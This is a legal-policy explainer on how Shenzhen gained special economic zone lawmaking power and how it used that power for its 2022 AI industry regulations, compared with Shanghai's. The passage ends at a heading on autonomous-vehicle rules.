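# Shenzhen's special economic zone lawmaking power and China's first local AI regulations

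## How Shenzhen gained the power to depart from national law, 1979 to 2021

Shenzhen is a city of more than 17 million people in Guangdong province, across the border from Hong Kong. Since 1992 its legislature has had the power, which few other places in China share, to make regulations that differ from national statutes and apply in their place within the city. In August 2022 the city used this power to adopt China's first local regulations devoted to artificial intelligence (the AI Regulations). The national legislature gave Shenzhen this power for reasons unrelated to AI, when it was a fast-growing city that wanted foreign investment. The terms of the power have not changed since.

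### The order of Chinese law

China's constitution ranks above all its other laws. The National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature, and its permanent body, the NPC Standing Committee, pass national laws, which rank second. The State Council, China's central government, issues administrative regulations, which rank third. Below these are the ordinary local regulations (地方性法规) that the people's congresses of provinces and larger cities make under their general powers. A lower rule may not conflict with a higher one, so if a national law requires a permit for some trade, a city cannot drop the permit. A city's regulations must also be consistent with those of its province.

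A special economic zone (SEZ) is an area where the central authorities allow economic rules that differ from those elsewhere in the country. Deng Xiaoping, then China's dominant leader, proposed "export special zones" in April 1979, according to *珠海經濟特區授權立法質量問題研究* (Zhong Xiaokai 鍾小凱, 2016), a study of lawmaking in the neighbouring Zhuhai zone by an official at that city's legislative research centre. By July the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council had agreed to trials in three Guangdong cities (Shenzhen, Zhuhai and Shantou) and in Xiamen, in Fujian province. They changed the name to special economic zones in May 1980. The NPC Standing Committee's *Regulations on Special Economic Zones in Guangdong Province* (1980) followed that August. Their stated purpose was economic cooperation and technical exchange with foreign countries.

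### Why the zones wanted laws of their own

The zones offered tax breaks and other favours, but most of these were based on policy papers, which Chinese officials call "red-headed documents" after their red letterheads. Hong Kong and foreign businesspeople did not trust these documents. Zhong quotes Yang Jingyu, later the chair of the NPC's Law Committee, who recalled that foreigners arriving in Shenzhen were uneasy about policy and trusted law more. A law was harder to undo, since changing it took a vote in a legislature rather than a new circular from an office, but Shenzhen had no legislature that could pass laws.

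In November 1981 the NPC Standing Committee authorised the people's congresses of Guangdong and Fujian to make economic regulations for the zones in their provinces. The provincial legislature in Guangzhou therefore made Shenzhen's early special rules, such as its 1984 provisions on foreign economic contracts. In April 1988 the NPC made all of Hainan, a new island province, a special economic zone and gave its provincial congress a similar power.

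In 1989, the State Council asked the NPC to let Shenzhen make its own laws, but the city had not yet elected a people's congress. According to a British record of 7 April 1989 in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office file *Relations between Hong Kong and China* (1989), Xu Jiatun, who headed China's unofficial mission in Hong Kong, told the colony's governor that some Hong Kong and Macau delegates thought the grant premature for that reason. He said they also believed a city should stay under its province. Xu liked the idea but thought the timing needed care. The NPC left the decision to its Standing Committee, to be made after Shenzhen had held its elections.

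The NPC Standing Committee voted to grant Shenzhen this power on 1 July 1992, a few months after Deng's tour of the south revived market reform. In remarks that Zhong reproduces, the committee's chairman, Wan Li, urged the city to learn from the laws of Hong Kong and foreign countries and to avoid any conflict with the constitution. The full NPC gave the same power to Xiamen in March 1994 and to Shantou and Zhuhai in March 1996.

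### The 1992 decision, clause by clause

The operative part of the 1992 decision is a single sentence. The National People's Congress repeated its wording almost exactly in the 1994 decision on Xiamen, *全国人民代表大会关于授权厦门市人民代表大会及其常务委员会和厦门市人民政府分别制定法规和规章在厦门经济特区实施的决定*.

Shenzhen's people's congress and its standing committee may make regulations, but the city government may make only rules (规章), which rank below regulations.

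When it uses its lawmaking power, Shenzhen must follow the *provisions* of the constitution but only the *basic principles* of laws and administrative regulations. A city rule can therefore depart from a particular article of a statute if it keeps to the principles behind it, but it cannot depart from any article of the constitution. A local rule that differs from national law and replaces it within the authorised area is called a deviation (变通).

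The decision does not define "basic principle". The closest thing to an official definition comes from an earlier explanation of a different delegation, to the State Council. In *关于“授权国务院在经济体制改革和对外开放方面可以制定暂行的规定或者条例的决定(草案)”的说明*, Wang Hanbin (王汉斌, 1985) told the NPC that rules under that delegation could depart from specific provisions in keeping with the general spirit of existing law, but that anything contradicting a basic principle had to go back to the NPC or its Standing Committee. By this test, a lower fee or a quicker procedure is clearly a detail, but a rule that protects creditors or workers could be argued to be either a detail or a basic principle.

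The regulations apply in the Shenzhen SEZ. After adopting them, the city must report them "for the record" (备案) to the NPC Standing Committee, the State Council and the standing committee of Guangdong's people's congress. This filing is not a request for permission, but it allows higher bodies to examine a regulation and have it changed or annulled. Under the later Legislation Law, the body that delegated a power can annul regulations that exceed it and, if necessary, revoke the power.

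The sentence does not list permitted subjects, set an expiry date or require results to be evaluated. Lu Banggui (盧邦貴) calls it a general, wholesale delegation in *經濟特區立法中的港澳元素及其法治價值*, a study of how Hong Kong and Macau influenced zone legislation.

### One city, two laws

In 1992 the zone covered only the southern strip of Shenzhen. Two large outer districts, Baoan and Longgang, belonged to the city but lay outside the zone, and officials soon had to ask which rules applied there. The NPC Standing Committee's *A Letter of the General Office of the Standing Committee* (1995), addressed to Guangdong, applied Shenzhen's regulations to the whole city but limited their clauses on special state policies to the zone. Where the city's regulations conflicted with Guangdong's in the outer districts, Guangdong's prevailed. A company in Longgang therefore had to check which clauses of a Shenzhen regulation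 applied to it.

The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2000), the statute on who may make which rules, replaced this arrangement with a cleaner one. Shenzhen received an ordinary lawmaking power for the whole city and kept its SEZ lawmaking power (经济特区立法权), which now applied only within the zone. The drawback was that neighbours on either side of the zone line could live under different regulations, which Zhong calls "one city, two laws". This lasted until the State Council extended the zone to the entire city from 1 July 2010, making it about five times as large. Both powers have applied to the whole city since then.

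They still differ in almost everything else:

| | SEZ regulations (经济特区法规) | Ordinary local regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict with national law | The city may depart from particular provisions but must respect the constitution and the basic principles of laws and administrative regulations | The city may not conflict with national law or with Guangdong's regulations |
| Subjects | No list | Since 2015, matters such as urban and rural construction and management, environmental protection, and historical and cultural protection; since 2023, also grassroots governance |
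| Guangdong's approval | Not needed | Needed before the regulation takes effect |
| Territory | The zone, which since 2010 means the whole city | The whole city |
| Filing | NPC Standing Committee, State Council and Guangdong's standing committee | NPC Standing Committee and State Council, through Guangdong |

The difference in permitted subjects mattered little until 2015, when the NPC gave lawmaking power to more than 200 further cities and, in return, confined city regulations to a short list of local matters. After that, a new Shenzhen regulation on an industry or a technology was much easier to justify under the SEZ power than under the city's ordinary power, even if it contradicted nothing in national law.

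In its rules for making regulations, Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress (2001) reserved SEZ regulations for measures that carry out special state policies for the zone, and for first trials of new systems, industrial upgrading and opening to foreign countries. Ordinary regulations were for spelling out national and provincial law, and for other matters that needed citywide rules. Articles 28 and 51 required Guangdong's approval for every ordinary regulation, while Article 59 required only that SEZ regulations be filed with the three higher bodies.

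The rulebook was an ordinary local regulation, so it had to go through the slower procedure. Shenzhen's congress adopted it on 31 March 2001, Guangdong approved it on 31 May, and it took effect on 1 October. It replaced lawmaking rules the city had adopted on its own in October 1992, within four months of the grant.

### The Legislation Law in three versions

The NPC has amended the Legislation Law twice, in 2015 and 2023, and the article numbers changed each time. Older commentary therefore cites numbers that now belong to other provisions.

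| Provision | 2000 | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regulations of cities | Art. 63 | Art. 72 | Art. 81 |
| SEZ regulations | Art. 65 | Art. 74 | Art. 84 |
| Deviations prevail inside the zone | Art. 81 | Art. 90 | Art. 101 |
| Filing | Art. 89 | Art. 98 | Art. 109 |

When a Shenzhen regulation conflicts with a statute, the rule in the third row tells a court which to apply. The court applies the regulation if its deviation from the statute is within the terms of the delegation.

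The substantive change is in the filing article, which since 2015 has required a zone to explain how its regulation deviates from laws, administrative regulations or local regulations. Under the 2000 version, a zone only had to submit the regulation, so a reviewer in Beijing had to find the deviations by comparing texts. This took considerable work for a city that legislated as much as Shenzhen. China Daily puts the city's total at 235 regulations by June 2020, without separating the two kinds. The explanation is still the city's own account, and the regulation can take effect before anyone in Beijing has read it.

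The article on SEZ regulations refers to delegation by the NPC, but Shenzhen received its delegation from the NPC's Standing Committee. The usual explanation is that the NPC had told the Standing Committee in 1989 to decide the matter.

### Trial first

Chinese officials justify this arrangement with the phrase "trial first" (先行先试), meaning that one place tries a rule before the centre decides whether to adopt it nationally. Wang argued in 1985 that China had too little experience with the questions raised by its economic reforms to write good statutes on them, but that the work could not wait. Major reforms should therefore begin as experiments. The legislature would then weigh their advantages and drawbacks and turn the policies that had worked into law.

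Wang also attached conditions. The State Council's rules would be provisional and could cover only economic reform and opening to the outside world, which excluded criminal law. When the NPC eventually legislated, contracts that foreign investors had signed under the provisional rules should stay valid until they expired. Shenzhen's grant seven years later kept the requirement to respect basic principles but dropped the provisional status, so the city can legally try a rule and keep it indefinitely.

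By contrast, the later *Decision of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress on Authorizing* lets China's central government adjust certain approvals in the free trade zones of Guangdong, Tianjin, Fujian and Shanghai for a three-year trial. The legislature is then to amend the law if the change has worked, or restore the old rule if it has not.

In the best-known academic account of the method, *Experimentation under Hierarchy* (2008), the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann asked how China restructured its state-owned firms against powerful vested interests. He answered that a series of policy experiments had gradually changed what was possible. Local governments try out policies, but the centre decides which results spread, a step that Chinese officials call going "from point to surface". In a companion article, *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise* (2008),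 Heilmann found that experiments worked where political elites could gain from new kinds of private and international business, but largely failed to deliver social goods, which would have needed active public supervision and strict enforcement from the centre.

Scholars disagree about who drives the process and about what Heilmann claimed. *Institutionalized trial and error*, a 2025 article, presents Heilmann's model as a bottom-up cycle. *Bottom Up Institutional Change and Growth in China*, also from 2025, counts him among those who credit a powerful centre with orchestrating reform, and objects that many reforms began with farmers, entrepreneurs and junior officials.

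Evidence from the years since Xi Jinping took power in 2012 tends to suggest that the central government, more than local officials, drives policy experimentation. In *A Supplement to Heilmann's “Experimentation Under Hierarchy”*, Tsai and Lin (2022) add a stage of "nationwide coordinated work" to Heilmann's model. *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China*, which draws on two cities' efforts to attract foreign investment, describes experimentation as formerly voluntary for local officials but now required of them.

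Zhong gives a rough breakdown of the 56 SEZ regulations that Zhuhai had made by April 2016. About a third came before any national law on their subject. Another third adapted, supplemented or refined national rules, and the rest dealt with needs such as city management and environmental protection. By this breakdown, only some of the second group deviated from national law in the strict sense. Zhong favours the power but complains that some zone regulations copy national law with light edits, and that some departments treat the right to deviate as a right to raise fines.

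### A worked example: company registration in 2013

Shenzhen's rules on commercial registration, which took effect on 1 March 2013, clearly departed from national law. Under the national system, someone opening a restaurant usually had to obtain the trade permits before registering the business. A limited company also needed at least 30,000 yuan of capital, with a fifth paid in at the start, and a certificate proving the payment.

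Shenzhen separated company registration from permitting. A restaurant company could now register, sign a lease and hire staff while it applied for its food permit, though it could not serve meals until the permit arrived. The registry recorded the capital that shareholders promised to pay and no longer required proof of payment. An annual report replaced the annual inspection.

The change in capital rules contradicted the Company Law, so an ordinary local regulation could not have made it. It is less clear whether the change respected the law's basic principles, since paid-in capital exists partly to protect creditors. *Experimental Legislation in China* (2018), a book on Shenzhen's delegated power, uses these rules as one of its two test cases for the vague phrase "basic principles."

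A year later Shenzhen had 116 registered businesses for every 1,000 people, the highest density in China according to China Daily. But that figure counts registrations, and when registering becomes cheap, people register companies that never trade. Zhuhai's registration reform took effect in the same month as Shenzhen's, and Zhong reports that Zhuhai had more than 144 registered businesses per 1,000 people by the end of 2015.

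National law soon followed. The State Council decided in October 2013 to reform capital registration, and in December the NPC Standing Committee amended the Company Law to drop the minimum capital, the payment deadlines and the proof of payment for most companies, with effect from 1 March 2014. The State Council also began to cut the list of permits that a business needed before it could register. The sequence matches Wang's model, except that the testing stage lasted less than eight months before the State Council decided. A rise in registrations could show up in that time, but it was hardly long enough to see what happens to creditors when shareholders don't pay the capital they promised. In December 2023 the Standing Committee partly reversed the change by revising the Company Law to require shareholders of a limited company to pay their promised capital within five years.

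### The power spreads to Shanghai

No other zone gained this power for 25 years after 1996. On 10 June 2021, the *Decision of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress to Authorize* (2021) gave Shanghai the power to make regulations for Pudong New Area, the city's financial and industrial district, which has never been an SEZ. The terms closely follow Shenzhen's, including the requirement to follow the basic principles of national law, and Shanghai must also explain any deviations when it files its regulations. On the same day, the Standing Committee passed a law that gave Hainan a further power to make regulations for its free trade port. The 2023 Legislation Law lists both powers in Article 84, directly after the SEZ power.

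## What the 2022 AI Regulations say and how they were made

### The mandate from Beijing

In October 2020 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a five-year plan of pilot reforms for Shenzhen. Xinhua's *China unveils plan to pilot reforms in Shenzhen* (2020) describes three stages: a first list of new powers in 2020, results by 2022 that other places could copy, and a model for the whole country by 2025. Shenzhen would try the reforms first, on subjects the central authorities had chosen in advance.

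The list of powers that came with the plan has 40 items, from stock-index futures to bonded fuel for ships. Item 21 encourages Shenzhen to make full use of its SEZ lawmaking power and gives it the right to experiment first in seven fields: AI, driverless vehicles, big data, biomedicine, health care, information services and personal bankruptcy. AI is listed first, but the item contains nothing more about it.

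The two offices were far more specific on some other subjects. Item 4, for example, let the city revise its zone regulations on labour relations so that more trades could use special working hours. For AI, the offices did not identify a national rule that was an obstacle or a problem that a local law should solve. Shenzhen's drafters therefore had a subject and a political reason to legislate, but they had to work out the content themselves.

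### From draft to final text

The city put the AI Regulations on its list of 222 key tasks for 2021, according to China Briefing's *Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), and sent a draft to the standing committee of its people's congress on 28 June. Guo's *China's hi-tech hub Shenzhen looks at legislation for digital economy* counts 18 drafts that legislators were reviewing at about that time, including ones on dispute resolution and surveillance cameras.

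Officials presented the draft mainly as a way to get products to market faster. DataGuidance's *Shenzhen* (2021) reports that they stressed a shorter approval and trial process for low-risk products. The congress published the draft on 14 July 2021 and took comments by email until 30 July. Its standing committee adopted the final text on 30 August 2022, and the AI Regulations took effect on 1 November.

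The description of risk changed most. Under the draft, as DataGuidance summarised it, anyone who researched or applied AI had to evaluate these ethical risks:

- AI acts outside the range that people planned, understand and can control.
- People misuse or abuse AI.
- AI infringes basic rights, such as those to property and privacy.
- AI judges a particular group unfairly.
- AI products damage social trust and social values.

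The final text has no such list. Under Article 72, developers and users must assess possible harm to national interests, public security, commercial order, and personal rights and interests. The draft mostly sorted risks by type of failure, while the final text sorts them by who or what is harmed. An engineer could have used the old list as a rough checklist, which is harder to do with "commercial order". But the new wording fits the national laws on national security, personal information and consumer protection that Article 72 relies on for penalties. That may be why the drafters preferred it, but they did not explain the change in the official interpretation, a commentary the city published with the regulations.

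Loss of control therefore disappeared as a named risk. A company may still find it while looking for harm to public security, but does not have to check for it specifically. "Secure and controllable" remains only as a general principle, in Articles 4 and 63. *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (2025), a study by the China Center for Information Industry Development, still lists loss of control among five ethical risks of AI. The other four overlap heavily with the Shenzhen draft.

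The ethics committee lost some of its role too. *Artificial intelligence in a digital age in China*, a law journal briefing on the draft by Lin, Xing and colleagues, describes a committee that would detect and decide on cases with serious social effects, such as algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes and data monopolies. The committee in the final text studies, advises and supervises, but has no express power to decide a case. The briefing also mentions a plan to try out free movement of data for AI applications between Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macau, but the final text contains nothing on this.

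South China Morning Post's *Shenzhen aims to be China’s artificial intelligence hub* reports that legislators deleted a fast-track review for testing medical AI products. According to China Briefing, the draft had only encouraged hospitals to streamline their reviews. Article 46 of the final version contains two other measures to speed up testing, described below, though the newspaper says the final version simply encourages hospitals to use AI.

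### Seventy-three articles

The final text, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated as Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* (2022), has seven chapters:

| Chapter | Articles | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General provisions | 1–12 | Purpose, definitions, departments' tasks, industry plan, standards, statistics, approach to supervision |
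| 2. Basic research and technology development | 13–25 | Laboratories, research funding, shared instruments, project evaluation, commercial use of research, freedom for leading researchers |
| 3. Industrial infrastructure | 26–36 | Networks, data centres, public data, personal data, computing power, open-source platforms, testing and certification |
| 4. Application scenarios | 37–46 | AI in government, courts, public services and business; products for vulnerable groups; scenario lists; product trials; a trading platform for chips; medical devices |
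| 5. Promotion | 47–62 | Funds, land, industrial parks, cooperation with Hong Kong, education, recruitment, insurance, intellectual property, awards, publicity, annual reports |
| 6. Governance | 63–72 | Principles, ethics committee, supervision, social experiments, self-regulation, staff training, complaints, explanation of algorithms, prohibited conduct |
| 7. Supplementary provisions | 73 | Date of entry into force |

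Fifty articles, in chapters 2 to 5, promote the industry, and ten govern it.

Article 2 defines AI as the simulation, extension or expansion of human intelligence by computers or equipment they control, through methods such as sensing the environment, acquiring knowledge and making deductions. The draft's definition was longer and failed to distinguish AI from the research that produces it. China Justice Observer's *Shenzhen to Issue China's First Local Regulations on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives that definition in full. The drafters based the final version on the State Council's 2017 AI development plan and consulted a national guideline on AI ethics and a Guangdong plan for the industry.

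The definition is still very wide. It does not require a system to learn from data or act with any independence, so a hand-written chess program would arguably count. This breadth does no harm when the city is counting companies or awarding grants, but the duties in Article 72 apply to everyone engaged in AI research and application, with no exemption for small firms or harmless products.

### Duties, permissions and encouragement

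English readers can easily overestimate how much of the text is binding. In the Chinese text, a duty usually carries the word 应当 (shall). Many of the promotion articles begin with 鼓励 (encourage) or 支持 (support) and contain no "shall", but CSET's translators wrote "we shall encourage" and "we shall support". CSET's translation of Article 41 also requires the city's industry department to fund companies' technical upgrades. The Chinese word there is 可以 (may), and a second translation, *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on Promoting the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022), translates it correctly.

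Most of the real duties fall on the city government. Only four articles place duties directly on private companies:

- **Article 33:** A company must de-identify personal data before it passes the data to others, unless other laws or regulations provide differently.
- **Article 69:** An AI company must write ethical norms into its staff code and train its staff in them.
- **Article 71:** A provider must explain certain algorithms.
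- **Article 72:** Anyone working with AI must assess its risks and avoid prohibited conduct.

Both translations of Article 33 use "anonymise" or "anonymous", which is stricter than the Chinese term, "de-identify". Under China's Personal Information Protection Law, someone could still link de-identified data to a person using additional information, whereas anonymisation is irreversible.

Among the promotion articles, a few create a definite duty or permission.

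Article 9 requires the city's statistics and industry departments to create a standard classification of the AI industry and collect figures on it. The drafters explain in the official interpretation that the national catalogue of industries did not include AI and that each region counted AI companies in its own way. The press coverage of the regulations shows the problem. The South China Morning Post cited the consultancy iiMedia Research, which valued China's AI industry at 150 billion yuan and expected it to pass 400 billion by 2025. Shenzhen Daily's *Sets of regulations take effect* (2022), published that November, reported that China's "core" AI industry had already passed 400 billion.

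Article 21 lets several teams with clearly different technical approaches win initial approval for the same kind of project. The city then assesses them at intervals and funds them according to the results. For example, if two laboratories propose rival designs for a medical imaging chip, officials can approve both instead of guessing which will work, then give more money to a project that is doing well.

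Article 31 requires the city government to build a platform for public data, with a directory and rules for sharing, and to open the data in stages by type and sensitivity. It does not name any dataset or set a deadline.

Article 38 requires state bodies and public enterprises and institutions to be among the first users of AI. CSET's translation seems to extend this duty to all enterprises, but the Chinese text covers only public ones. The duty would be hard to enforce because the article sets no target, date or budget.

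Article 43 requires the industry department to regularly publish an "application scenario list" of public tasks for which the government invites companies to propose AI products. For instance, a hospital that wants to shorten its queues could have the problem put on the list, and companies from inside or outside mainland China could offer solutions.

Article 44 permits trials of an AI product for which China has no national or local standard, and it uses the words "trial first". The product must be low-risk and meet advanced international standards, and it must not be in a field that involves national security, the public interest or citizens' personal safety. A talking museum guide, for example, would probably qualify. Local newspapers chose this provision for their headlines, as in Shenzhen Daily's *Legislation allows city to pilot AI products and services* (2022).

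Article 46 encourages hospitals to recognise each other's ethical reviews of clinical trials, so that a company testing a device at three hospitals might need one review instead of three. It also allows inspection reports to be accepted from independent laboratories that national regulators recognise.

### The governance articles

The drafters chose to regulate lightly. In the official interpretation, they describe their approach as "comprehensive promotion and reasonable and necessary regulation". They wanted to give the industry enough flexibility and room to develop while holding to a "bottom line" on national security, the public interest and individual rights. They also noted that China had no national AI law and that AI governance worldwide was only gradually taking shape. Article 10 likewise requires daily supervision to be "inclusive and prudent".

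Articles 63 and 64 list eight principles, including fairness, respect for privacy and shared responsibility, and divide the work of governance among government, industry bodies, companies and the public. Article 68 leaves industry bodies to regulate their members, and Article 70 encourages people to report violations.

#### The ethics committee

Article 65 requires the city government to set up an AI ethics committee. Its duties are to:

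- study and draft ethical and safety norms for AI;
- build a system for managing such norms;
- analyse how data and algorithms affect information rights, social ethics and employment;
- publish guidelines, white papers and examples of good practice;
- assess and supervise how local AI companies follow the norms;
- carry out other suitable activities.

The article does not specify who sits on the committee, when it must start work, or what it can do to a company that ignores it. The industry department handles the committee's daily work. Article 6 also puts this department in charge of developing the industry, and it receives complaints under Article 70, so the officials responsible for the growth of Shenzhen's AI companies would also investigate their misconduct. The city's November 2024 plan on science ethics gave a broader coordinating role to a body with its office in the science and technology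 bureau.

#### Two tracks of supervision

Article 66 introduces graded and categorised supervision, whose strictness depends on an AI application's risk, setting and reach. The article requires advance assessment and risk warnings for high-risk applications, and advance disclosure and later tracking for medium- and low-risk ones.

Lin and colleagues compare the draft's version of this to the European Union's proposal for risk-based regulation of AI, which the European Commission had published three months earlier. The resemblance is limited because the Commission listed high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, and specified what their providers had to do. Shenzhen's legislators left these details to measures that the city government would issue separately, with no deadline. Until those measures are issued, a company cannot tell which track its product is on, whether it must make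 the assessment itself, to whom it must disclose, or whether it has to wait for approval.

#### Social experiments

Article 67 requires the science and technology department to organise "social experiments" that study how AI changes people's behaviour, income and state of mind, and how it affects employment and fairness. The industry department must monitor AI's development and adjust industrial policy in response. This could produce useful evidence about AI, but neither Article 67 nor Article 62's requirement for an annual report on the industry plan obliges anyone to check whether the AI Regulations themselves work. This is an odd gap, since the drafters described the law as a pilot.

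#### Explanation, prohibited conduct and liability

Article 71 covers algorithms used in public decision-making and in commercial fields that involve the public interest. Providers must explain these algorithms in a way that helps the public understand them. The duty is to the public in general, so the article does not give a person turned down by an algorithm a right to the reasons for that decision.

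Article 72 starts with the duty to review ethics and assess risks, and goes on to prohibit:

- products and services that endanger national security or the public interest;
- violations of privacy or personal information rights;
- products and services that endanger physical or mental health;
- discrimination against users on grounds such as race, sex, nationality, ethnicity or religion;
- price discrimination or consumer fraud based on users' habits, preferences or ability to pay;
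- the use of deep synthesis, the Chinese term for technology such as deepfakes, for prohibited acts;
- other violations of laws, regulations or ethical norms.

Several of these prohibitions depend on other rules. The deep synthesis prohibition, for example, covers only acts that are already "prohibited", and national regulators did not issue dedicated rules on the technology until November 2022.

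The last paragraph of Article 72 provides for violations to be punished under the Civil Code and national laws on security, personal information and consumer protection. The city did not create any fine of its own. The paragraph applies only to violations of "the preceding paragraph", which in Chinese drafting means the one immediately before it, here the list of prohibited acts. The duty to assess risks is in the paragraph before that list, so a company that never makes an assessment breaks the AI Regulations but faces no penalty under them. The same is true of a company that never explains its algorithm under Article 71.

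### A worked example: a hospital triage tool

Suppose a Shenzhen company has written software for emergency departments that uses patients' symptoms, pulse and blood pressure to suggest who should see a doctor first. A public hospital in the city wants to try it.

The company would first look at Article 44, which might allow a trial even though no Chinese standard exists for such a tool. The product would have to be low-risk, and the AI Regulations contain no test for that. The company could argue that the risk is low because a nurse makes the final decision. But Article 44 excludes fields that involve citizens' personal safety, and emergency medicine surely does, since a patient whom the software ranks too low could die in the waiting room. The company could reply that Article 46 encourages hospitals to use AI for "auxiliary decision-making", which is a fair description of its product, but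 that article does not waive any requirement. If national rules class the software as a medical device, the company would still have to register it.

Under Article 66, the tool is probably high-risk in the ordinary sense of the word, so the company should expect an assessment before hospitals use it. But if officials decided that the nurse's role made it medium-risk, disclosure would be enough. The text supports either answer, and the difference matters to the company because an assessment could take months.

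Article 71 probably requires the company to explain its algorithm, because a public hospital is deciding who gets urgent care, or at least because the company does business in a field that involves the public interest. That also makes the company less likely to qualify for a trial, since Article 44 excludes such fields. A poster in the waiting room that lists what the software measures might be enough of an explanation. The company would not have to tell a patient why she waited three hours.

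Article 72 requires a risk assessment, and the company at least knows that this must cover harm to patients. It can choose its own method and need not publish the result or send it to anyone. Suppose the assessment shows that the software ranks women with heart attacks too low because the company trained it mostly on men's records. The article bans discrimination against "users" because of their sex, but it is unclear whether patients count as users or only the hospital does, and whether the ban covers unintended bias. Older patients are in an even weaker position because age is not on the list of prohibited grounds, though the Chinese wording ends in 等 ("and so on"), which leaves room to add it.

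A patient who is harmed would rely on national law. The Civil Code lets her claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective medical device or from the hospital that used it, as it did before Shenzhen passed the AI Regulations. Her lawyer might still use the regulations to argue that a missing risk assessment is a sign of carelessness, if a court were willing to accept that.

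## Whether the AI Regulations needed the special power

Formally, Shenzhen made the AI Regulations under its SEZ lawmaking power. Article 1 of the Chinese text bases them on the "basic principles" (基本原则) of relevant laws and administrative regulations. Legislators use this wording for SEZ regulations, but in ordinary local regulations they normally cite the laws without mentioning basic principles. CSET's English translation omits "basic principles", so its readers cannot tell from Article 1 which power the city used.

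The formula shows only that Shenzhen claimed the right to depart from national law. Whether it did so depends on the individual articles.

### What counts as a deviation

In *改革型地方立法变通机制的反思与重构*, Wang Jianxue (王建学, 2022), a law professor at Tianjin University, defines a deviation as a direct conflict that the national legislature has authorised. A direct conflict contradicts the text of a higher rule, while an indirect one contradicts its purpose, principles or spirit.

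A lawyer identifies a deviation by finding a national rule on the same point and asking whether someone could obey both rules. A company that registered without proof of capital under Shenzhen's 2013 rules could not also comply with national law. If no national rule covers the point, the city is filling a gap and does not need a power to deviate. A stricter local rule is often compatible with national law too, because a company can satisfy both by following the stricter one.

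### The likeliest candidates

Article 44 permits trials of low-risk AI products that have no national or local standard. China's Standardization Law does not generally forbid such trials. The Product Quality Law requires products that could endanger people to be safe even where no standard exists, but Article 44 excludes fields that involve personal safety. A museum could probably have tried out a talking guide before November 2022 without breaking any law. Article 44 may still help when a cautious official would otherwise refuse a trial because there was no standard. It would deviate from national law only if it also waived a permit that national law requires, and its wording does not do that.

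The case that Article 46, on medical devices, needed the special power is even weaker. Both its measures, on ethical reviews and on inspection reports, had national precedents. In October 2017 the central authorities told hospitals running a trial together to accept the lead hospital's ethical review. The State Council's medical device regulations, as revised in 2021, already provided for testing by laboratories that the national certification and drug authorities had jointly approved. Shenzhen could not have changed much anyway, because provincial and national drug regulators register medium- and high-risk devices, which include most diagnostic software.

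The governance articles mostly add duties, such as risk assessment, that a company can carry out without breaking national law. Article 66 left the details to later measures. It might have led to a deviation if the city had then required approval for software that national law lets anyone sell. The drafters did not fully use even their ordinary powers, because Article 72 leaves penalties to national law, while the Administrative Penalty Law allows local regulations to create their own fines.

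So the AI Regulations probably contain no clear deviation. Shenzhen had other reasons to use the SEZ power, which let it legislate beyond the short list of subjects allowed for ordinary city regulations and without Guangdong's approval.

Shenzhen often chooses SEZ regulations over ordinary ones. Wang counts 33 new SEZ regulations in the city for every ordinary one between the 2015 amendment and the end of 2021. The ratio was 21 to 1 in Shantou, 20 to 1 in Zhuhai and 27 to 3 in Xiamen. Most of these SEZ regulations dealt with matters that ordinary regulations usually cover. Zhuhai replaced its ordinary regulation on drainage with an SEZ one. Wang cites the legal scholar Lin Yan, who complains that some zones do this to avoid the subject limits and approval procedure for ordinary regulations, and that this departs from the purpose of the power.

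### Shanghai did it without the power

Shanghai's legislature adopted its own AI regulations on 22 September 2022, 23 days after Shenzhen's. It already had the power to deviate from national law in Pudong, but it used its ordinary power to legislate for the whole city. Shanghai ranks as a province, so the list of permitted subjects does not apply to it and no province has to approve its regulations. Article 1 of the official English version of the *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence* (Shanghai Municipal People's Congress, 2022) refers to "the relevant laws and administrative rules" and does not mention basic principles.

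The two cities' rules on governance are close:

| | Shenzhen | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI | Advance assessment and risk warnings | A list of products and services, with a compliance review |
| Medium- and low-risk AI | Advance disclosure and later tracking | Advance disclosure and later control, to promote "trial first" |
| Detailed rules on risk | City government to issue separately | City government to issue separately |
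| Ethics body | Committee that drafts norms and supervises how companies follow them | Expert committee that drafts guidelines, advises, and assesses risks in key fields such as health and public safety |
| Algorithms that affect the public interest | Providers must explain them | City encourages providers to explain them and submit evaluation reports |
| Minor violations | No special provision | Departments may list violations that they will not punish |

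Some of Shanghai's provisions are more protective than Shenzhen's. The Chinese text of Shanghai's regulations bans discrimination against users by age and occupation, two grounds that Shenzhen's list does not mention. It also forbids employers to set discriminatory conditions when they use AI to recruit, promote or schedule workers, and it requires public services that use AI to offer alternatives where elderly or disabled people need them. But Shanghai's regulations do not expressly task the city's ethics committee with supervising companies, and they lack even a general clause on penalties.

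Article 65 lets city departments list minor offences in the AI industry for which they will give criticism or guidance instead of a fine. For example, a start-up that left a detail out of a required notice might get a warning call. This provision looks the most like a departure from national law, but it covers only offences that officials may leave unpunished "according to law", and the Administrative Penalty Law already exempts minor violations that the offender corrects promptly and that cause no harm. Shanghai also promised to explore "sandbox" supervision, in which companies try products while a regulator monitors them and relaxes some rules. It did not say which rules, and under its ordinary power it could not have relaxed national ones.

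Shenzhen was the first to publish a draft and adopt a regulation. But Shanghai's regulations were the first local AI regulations in China to take effect, on 1 October 2022, a month before Shenzhen's. They were also the first at the provincial level.

### The car regulations that did need it

Shenzhen had used the SEZ power much more boldly two months earlier. On 23 June 2022 its legislators adopted regulations on intelligent connected vehicles, meaning cars that can drive themselves at least some of the time. The regulations took effect on 1 August and divide these cars into three types. A conditionally automated car drives itself but needs a person ready to take over. A highly automated car does not need that person under set conditions, such as certain roads or weather. A fully automated car can drive itself anywhere.

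#### Which cars can be sold

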